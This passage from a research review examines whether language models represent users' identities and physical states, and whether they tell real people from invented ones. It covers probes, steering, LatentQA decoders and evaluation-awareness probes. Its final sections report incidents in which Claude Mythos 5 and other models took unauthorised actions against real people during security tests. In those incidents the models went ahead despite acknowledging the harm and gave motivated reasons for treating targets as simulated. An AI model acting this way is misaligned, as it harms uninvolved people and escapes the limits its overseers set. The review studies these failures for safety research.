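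Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but didn't always remove it. In Gemma, if a user said they were white or non-binary and then mentioned things associated with another group, the probe assigned them to the stereotyped group 56 to 74 percent of the time and to the stated group 24 to 39 percent. These ranges also cover users of any race whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. Llama was robust to most stereotypes except those about gender, where the probe assigned the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. In answers to indirect questions, only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often, and only for gender.

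These errors seem to count against the idea that the model keeps a record of a particular person, because an explicit statement should outweigh a taste for miso soup. But the probes may exaggerate the errors. In neutral conversations where nobody had stated an age, the readings for Llama and Gemma drifted towards "child", which suggests that probes trained on introductions become unreliable later in a conversation.

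Steering helped the models recover an identity the user had stated. When the researchers steered the activations towards the group the user had named, that group was the model's most likely completion in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in all of them for many groups. Steering towards "no information" generally failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions. There may be no single direction that represents having no information about a user.

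### Real users are harder to read

Real conversations rarely contain as many as six stereotypes. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses two collections of conversations whose participants had described themselves in a survey. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States, and most of these conversations began with a prepared prompt.

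The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. They kept each participant's conversations together when splitting the data, so a probe could not score well by picking up on an individual's writing style. They measured performance with macro F1, which has a maximum of 1 and gives every group equal weight. For each group, it combines the share of people assigned to the group who belong there with the share of its members the probe identifies. The best scores were about 0.4 for choosing among all the groups and about 0.7 for choosing between two equally common ones, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes generally scored above chance in some of the later layers, and did best on whether the user was a native speaker of English.

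A larger model, Kimi K2.6, had similar trouble when the researchers simply asked it to describe the users in PRISM.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Always choosing the most common group |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Gender | 58.6% | 49.8% |
| English proficiency | 70.4% | 58.9% |
| Education | 33.0% | 59.7% |
| Marital status | 58.3% | 59.3% |
| Ethnicity | 68.4% | 73.2% |
| Religion | 58.8% | 59.9% |

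Kimi never placed a user in the oldest group, 55 and over. The researchers had switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so it might do better with reasoning on.

The researchers take the low probe scores as a sign that models don't clearly encode these attributes in linear form. The conversations may instead contain too little information for any probe to score high. Someone who asks how to pay off a credit card, for example, gives few clues to their religion. Kimi's results fit that explanation too. The two sets of experiments are compatible because models pick up strong cues, but ordinary conversations contain few of them.

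A model's advice can still vary from user to user. The researchers added questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and medicine to the end of each conversation. Where groups differed significantly, recommended salaries differed by an average of about $360 between the most distinct groups. Recommendations in individual conversations differed by up to $20,000. The conversation's topic was the best predictor of these differences. People who had talked about luxury travel got higher figures, and people who had mentioned a job search got lower ones.

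In PRISM, however, most of the variation in Gemma's recommendations came from something other than topic or group, at least with topics as broad as the dataset's 22 categories. Recommendations to two people of the same group differed by $1,494 on average if they had discussed the same topic and by $1,678 if they hadn't. Belonging to different groups added at most $14 to the difference.

The medical questions bear most directly on the user's body. One is whether somebody who has slept badly for several days should treat the problem at home or see a doctor. Models were more likely to recommend medical attention after a conversation about pets or an adventurous holiday than after one about creative writing. None of these topics has an obvious bearing on insomnia, so a model that based its advice on a representation of the user's health should not change that advice after a conversation about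 pets.

### Asking a decoder about the user

Building a separate probe for every attribute is laborious, and each probe can only return the labels in its training data. LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced in 2024, replaces the probe with a second language model called a decoder. Researchers insert activations from the model under study into the decoder and ask it a question in ordinary language, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

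In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the AI research organisation Transluce applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They looked for what they call the model's revealed belief, which is the attribute its replies imply the user has, whether or not the user has it. For example, if a model tells a user to renew their driving licence at an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

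They made the training data in four steps:

1. They wrote instructions to the model that revealed one attribute, for example that the user exercises a few times a month. There were 80 kinds of attribute, each with 3 to 20 possible values.
2. They added a question whose answer should depend on the attribute, such as how many calories the user should eat in a day.
3. Another model judged which value the reply assumed. They kept an example only if this matched the instructions and the reply leaned towards that value more than it did without them. This left 78,964 examples for the smaller model and 109,514 for the larger one.
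4. They trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the activations, using only those at the user's question so that it could not read the attribute directly from the instructions.

The decoder could also answer questions about attributes left out of its training, such as gender, religion and region. On PRISM conversations, the 8B decoder identified the user's gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time. This was better than a linear probe trained on the users' true genders, although that probe used activations from only five tokens.

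The decoder did less well in other comparisons. When users described themselves in ways that hinted at their country, occupation or religion, asking the model directly worked better than a decoder that had not trained on all the attributes. For the 70B model, the decoder got 47 percent of PRISM users' genders right, compared with 26 and 6 percent for two ways of asking the model. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models improve. But guessing the same gender for every PRISM user would also get about 47 percent right, so the decoder had not learned much about these users either.

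Revealed beliefs are hard to measure in real conversations. When the researchers asked the 8B model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They settled on asking for a Wikipedia-style biography box and an obituary, but these requests worked only for gender and only in the smaller model.

The decoder may also be making the inference itself, rather than reading it from the model. If a user mentions kimchi stew, the model's activations will carry information about the stew, and the decoder, which is also a language model, can work out "South Korea" from that. This could be happening even if the decoder's answers match the model's revealed belief more closely than the truth, because the decoder began as a copy of the model and would tend to draw the same conclusions from the same clues.

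### Changing the user's country

Editing the activations helps address this doubt because it leaves the user's words unchanged. Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. They then checked whether the model's own output had changed.

A decoder connected to every layer could steer the model fairly well. One that read only a middle layer described users just as accurately, but edits that changed its answer had much less effect on the model. Even with the all-layer decoder, edits flipped its answer almost at once but changed the model's output more gradually, so an edit can change the decoder's answer without yet changing what the model does.

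A second experiment steered the model without using the decoder. The researchers identified the neurons that led the model to give France (14 neurons), India (26) or South Korea (8) as a user's country. When they strengthened one of these sets while the model processed the user's message, the model's answer moved towards that country. The decoder's answer followed reasonably closely, although the decoder had not been trained on such edits. This is the best evidence that the decoder reads something the model uses.

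In all of these experiments, the model filled in a biography box. For the neuron edits, the box stopped just after "country =", so the neurons might raise the probability of the word "France" without making the model treat the user as being in France. A request that doesn't call for the country's name would be a better test. If strengthening the France neurons made the model give a French emergency number to a user who had smelled gas, the model would be acting as if the user were in France.

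Transluce has since developed the approach further. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train interpretability assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, and these assistants can also reveal attributes of the user.

### Categories more than bodies

These studies mostly examine demographic attributes such as gender, education, religion, marital status and employment. These attributes affect a chatbot's replies, and researchers chose them largely because they worry about unequal treatment. The studies don't report results for a user's illness, injury or disability. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vishnu Hari and colleagues on questions that mention a disability, but the finding they draw from it is that models then more readily associate a neutral question with a particular race or gender.

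Age is one of three attributes that relate more closely to the body. It has physical consequences, but the probes sort users into broad groups such as "child" and "older adult", and the cues are interests like dinosaurs. Researchers could test whether the model represents the physical effects of age by steering it towards "child" and asking how many painkillers the user may take. If the reply used simpler words but gave the same dose, the direction would encode how to talk to children, not what their bodies can tolerate.

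Location is the second. PRISM records the regions where each user was born and now lives, and Choi and colleagues' data include countries. These are long-term facts about a person. They would be the same whether a user was at home in bed or stuck on a mountain in fog, though the user's needs would be very different.

The third is how often the user exercises, one of the 80 attributes in Choi and colleagues' training data. Exercise affects how much a person needs to eat, which is what the question about calories tests. The same procedure would work for a physical condition. The instructions could say that the user has a broken wrist, and the question could be what to do at the weekend. A reply that left out kayaking would show that the model had taken the wrist into account. A matched version in which the user's neighbour has the broken wrist would show whether the model had linked the injury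 to the right person.

Choi and colleagues' obituary prompt could serve the same purpose. They used it only to see which gender the model assumed, but an obituary also gives an age and often a cause of death. If a user had mentioned years of dialysis while asking for help with a spreadsheet, the obituary might show whether the model linked the treatment to how long that person would live.

So far, the dose experiment, in which a fear vector rose with the amount of Tylenol a user had taken, gives more evidence about how models represent the user's physical state than any of the demographic probes. The codes for the present speaker and the other speaker work for any two characters, and every reading in this research, including those from the dose experiment and the probes, was taken while the model was processing text. An ordinary chatbot computes nothing between messages, so if the user who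 took 8,000 mg stops replying, no activation could represent the silence.

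## Do models represent real people differently from invented ones?

A detailed representation of injuries, places or lifespans doesn't show that a model represents anyone as real, because fictional people have these attributes too. Anna Karenina has a body, a home in St Petersburg and a death at a railway station, and Tolstoy describes all three in more detail than written records do for most people who have lived. The difference between real and fictional people matters because a chatbot should respond differently to the same physical details. If a novelist asks what happens to a character who swallows sixteen headache tablets, a good answer describes plausible symptoms, but if the user's brother has swallowed them, it starts with an emergency number.

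Some of the earlier findings also apply to fiction. Claude uses the same emotion codes for any two characters, and models treat a peanut as animate when a story does. A representation of whether someone really existed would be a separate property, and it would have to pass the same three tests as the others. A model would also have to bind that property to the right person, because stories mix real and invented people. *War and Peace*, for example, puts Napoleon and Prince Andrei on the same battlefield, but only Napoleon existed outside the book.

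### Invented or merely unfamiliar

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real things. The questions covered capitals, science, culture and geography, and people were not a separate category. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUC 1.000).

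Much of the distinction between real and invented things can be made from the names alone. "Norlandia" sounds invented, and the length of the name's input embedding was enough to classify 83 percent of the questions correctly. One attention head that separated real from invented things perfectly also separated well-known real things from obscure ones, with an AUC of 0.993. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the signal tracks how familiar something is to the model, as well as whether it exists. This is consistent with Ferrando and colleagues, who found features for known and unknown names.

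The signal was also hard to use to control the model's answers. Adding the direction that best separated the two sets made the model invent more answers, and strengthening a dictionary feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times did not make it refuse more often. A different direction, built from the opening words of cautious replies, cut the share of invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent. However, Ferrando and colleagues got the same model to decline questions by strengthening a feature for unrecognised names, so the choice of feature and layer probably matters.

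A test for people would have to vary existence and familiarity separately:

| | Much written about | Little written about |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Florence Nightingale | A bus driver named once in a local newspaper |
| Invented | Sherlock Holmes | The hero of an unpublished novel |

A probe for existence should separate the rows, and a probe for familiarity should separate the columns. Galeone and colleagues mostly compared the top left cell (real and familiar) with the bottom right one (invented and unfamiliar), which either probe should separate.

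Genre could explain a clean split between real and invented people. Texts about Holmes mention novels, adaptations and Arthur Conan Doyle, so researchers could probably separate him from Nightingale using only averaged word vectors. A harder test would include real people who appear mainly in historical novels and invented people described in the style of a news report. If a probe trained on Holmes and Nightingale grouped Tolstoy's Napoleon with the invented people, it would be detecting genre.

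### True in the story

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in the book but not in the real world, so a truth probe could reasonably classify it as true or false. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) labelled it true in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within stories and moral judgements. The fictional set had about 600 true and 600 false statements.

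Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement, and probes trained on one kind also worked well on the others. The direction that a probe finds for real-world truth therefore also largely separates correct statements about a story from incorrect ones. "Holmes lived in Baker Street" would count as true in much the same way as "Popper was born in Vienna", so a user can't learn from a truth probe which of the two men existed.

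Ying and colleagues then removed the directions that worked for every kind of statement, followed by those that worked for several kinds. Some of the remaining directions separated true from false statements about stories but were near chance on other kinds of statements. These directions are not an internal mark of fiction, because they don't distinguish stories from facts. Surface cues may also contribute, since a language model wrote the fictional statements, and Ying and colleagues warn that this could have introduced misleading patterns.

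In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) instead labelled fiction as neither true nor false. Their statements were about cities, medicines and word meanings. One was "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." To control for spelling, they also made up statements whose letter pairs were about as common as those in the fictional statements. They tested 21 open models.

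In one experiment, researchers retrained their probes with fictional statements labelled as true and counted how many real truths the probes then rejected. The probes lost less than 2 percent of the truths about cities, less than 4 percent of those about medicines and less than 8 percent of those about word meanings. This is weak evidence of where models place fiction by default, because a probe with thousands of weights can usually learn to accept an extra group of statements while still accepting the old one. A more informative test would train a probe without any fiction and then check where the fictional statements fell.

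The models' answers changed much more. Dies and colleagues placed 100 statements from one group before a question about a real city. After familiar fiction, the median model rejected 27 percent of the real-world truths it had previously accepted, compared with 51 to 53 percent after newly invented statements. Neither Bikini Bottom nor a newly invented town exists, so existence can't account for the difference. Dies and colleagues attribute it mainly to familiarity. The invented statements were the least familiar, as measured by the models' own word probabilities.

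### Reading a story and playing a part

Some evidence does suggest that models keep a story apart from the facts. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. They summed the separation over a set of questions:

margin = sum of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

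A positive margin means that right answers lie further towards the factual end, and a negative one means that the order has reversed.

The researchers then put a conversation before the questions. In one conversation, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. For questions on that subject, the margin turned negative and the model's accuracy fell from 78 percent to zero. The conversation had little effect on basic science questions. When the conversation instead contained a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story barely moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious had a larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the chakra conversation.

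The model's activations therefore depend on whether it has told a story or played a part. This difference applies to the passage, though, not to the people in it. The user had asked for a story, so the wording of the request already signalled fiction. Lampinen and colleagues think the reversals follow the role the model is playing. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped each time the speaker changed. A user who acts out a scene with a chatbot might shift what the chatbot represents as factual, even though both would call the scene fiction.

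*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of a past era believed with falsehoods they did not. The direction separating the two was nearly perpendicular to the direction for truth, so a model can encode what a character would accept separately from what is true. The paper also warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

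A label that marks a text as untrue may have little effect on what a model learns from it. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports training models on false documents explicitly labelled as false. The models easily recognised the warning when asked, but the training still shifted their beliefs towards the documents' contents. Clear warnings weakened the effect only for egregious falsehoods. Most pages of a novel carry no such warning, so a model might learn facts about a character without storing that the character is invented.

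### Test or real use

Researchers have also looked for signs that models represent whether a whole situation is real, by training probes to tell whether a model is being tested or in real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes from the difference between average activations in the two settings and compared them with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. These comparisons matter because test prompts tend to be longer and more structured than ordinary ones, as *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) notes.

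*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) shows how much a prompt's format can distort the results. When prompts from real use were formatted like a benchmark, standard probes classified more than 94 percent of them as tests, at every layer examined. Probes trained on pairs that varied format and setting (test or real use) independently learned to identify the setting. The models therefore encode something about the setting beyond the prompt's layout, though standard probes mostly fail to detect it.

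*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. In each pair, one prompt reads like a user asking for help and the other refers to a test or benchmark. The matching controls for layout, but a probe could still succeed by detecting words like "benchmark".

Even a perfect probe of this kind would not identify real people. A user in a genuine conversation can ask about a fictional character such as Sherlock Holmes, and tests can involve real people, as several security tests did in 2026.

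### Real people caught up in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on cybersecurity exercises that had simulated targets but gave access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it acted against a software maintainer unconnected to the exercise. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

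The full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes how AISI reran the episode without internet access. During a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real human unrelated to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the plan.

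After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. After 16 additions, it still went ahead in every run. Adding an explicit instruction to leave the maintainer alone stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models, and six of them often went ahead even in circumstances where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, did not go ahead, but it more often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test.

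The models' written reasoning seldom made clear what they took the maintainer to be. When a model went ahead, it mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found pointed towards simulation. The researchers describe this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by the aim of finishing the task.

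Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers incidents in which the prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. For one incident, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence in isolation to other copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 percent of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated evidence as a sign of the real internet for only 1 percent of its actions.

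Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the system was real. At one decision point, this raised the share of replays in which the model said the system was real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45 percent. But when a single line stated that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by its original route, though in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

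This looks inconsistent with the AISI result, in which plain statements about the maintainer changed nothing. Where the text was placed may be part of the reason. Anthropic's line appeared in the latest output the model received, whereas AISI's additions were spread through a long summary. A reminder about which systems the exercise covered stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came last, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

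Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the action. An internal research model stopped when it recognised a company's name, but in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. It always backed off when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, compared with 14 percent of the time when they used a neutral opening.

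### Missing, unused or outweighed

All of this behaviour fits at least three accounts of what happened inside the models. The activations may not have distinguished a real person from a simulated one when the model acted. The activations may have contained this distinction, but it didn't affect the action. Or the distinction may have made the harmful action less likely, but not enough to outweigh whatever was pushing the model to finish the task.

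A correct answer to a separate question doesn't rule out the first account, because the question may prompt the model to work out something it hadn't already represented. Models seem to work out the contents of boxes this way. If a model goes ahead in every run, that doesn't establish the second account either, because the evidence may have weakened its tendency to act without changing the outcome.

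To tell the accounts apart, researchers would first need a probe for whether the model represents a target as real. They could train it on pairs of task records that differ only in that respect, with equally unfamiliar names, and test it on evidence worded in new ways. They would then read it just before the model commits to an action, without asking any question, and change the activations along its direction:

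effect = P(harmful action, mark set to "simulated") − P(harmful action, mark set to "real")

| Reading before the action | Effect of changing the mark | Most likely account |
|---|---|---|
| Same for real and simulated people | Not informative | Missing, or the probe failed to find it |
| Different | No larger than for a random direction | Present but unused |
| Different | Positive, but the action stays likely | Outweighed |

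If a model acts in nearly every run, counting actions would hide a small effect, so researchers should measure the probability it assigns to the first step. They should also check that the same change alters the model's answer to "Is this person real?" If the answer changed but the action didn't, the model would be using the mark only when it talks about the person. That conclusion would still be provisional, because another direction might carry the information that affects actions.

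Anthropic has tried something like the first step, using a tool that turns activations into short descriptions. Mythos 5's text explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of them (19 percent), the descriptions indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not. A second tool detected words of doubt, such as "perhaps", at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in a control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive, partly because the first tool can produce false descriptions. It would help to know how often the same signal appears when the environment really is simulated.

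The descriptions Anthropic quotes are about networks, web pages and databases. A model could represent an internet connection as real and still represent the maintainer at the other end as a program, as Mythos 5's reasoning about the instruction file suggests. To separate the two, the task records would need one version with a human maintainer and another with an automated account, both on the real internet.
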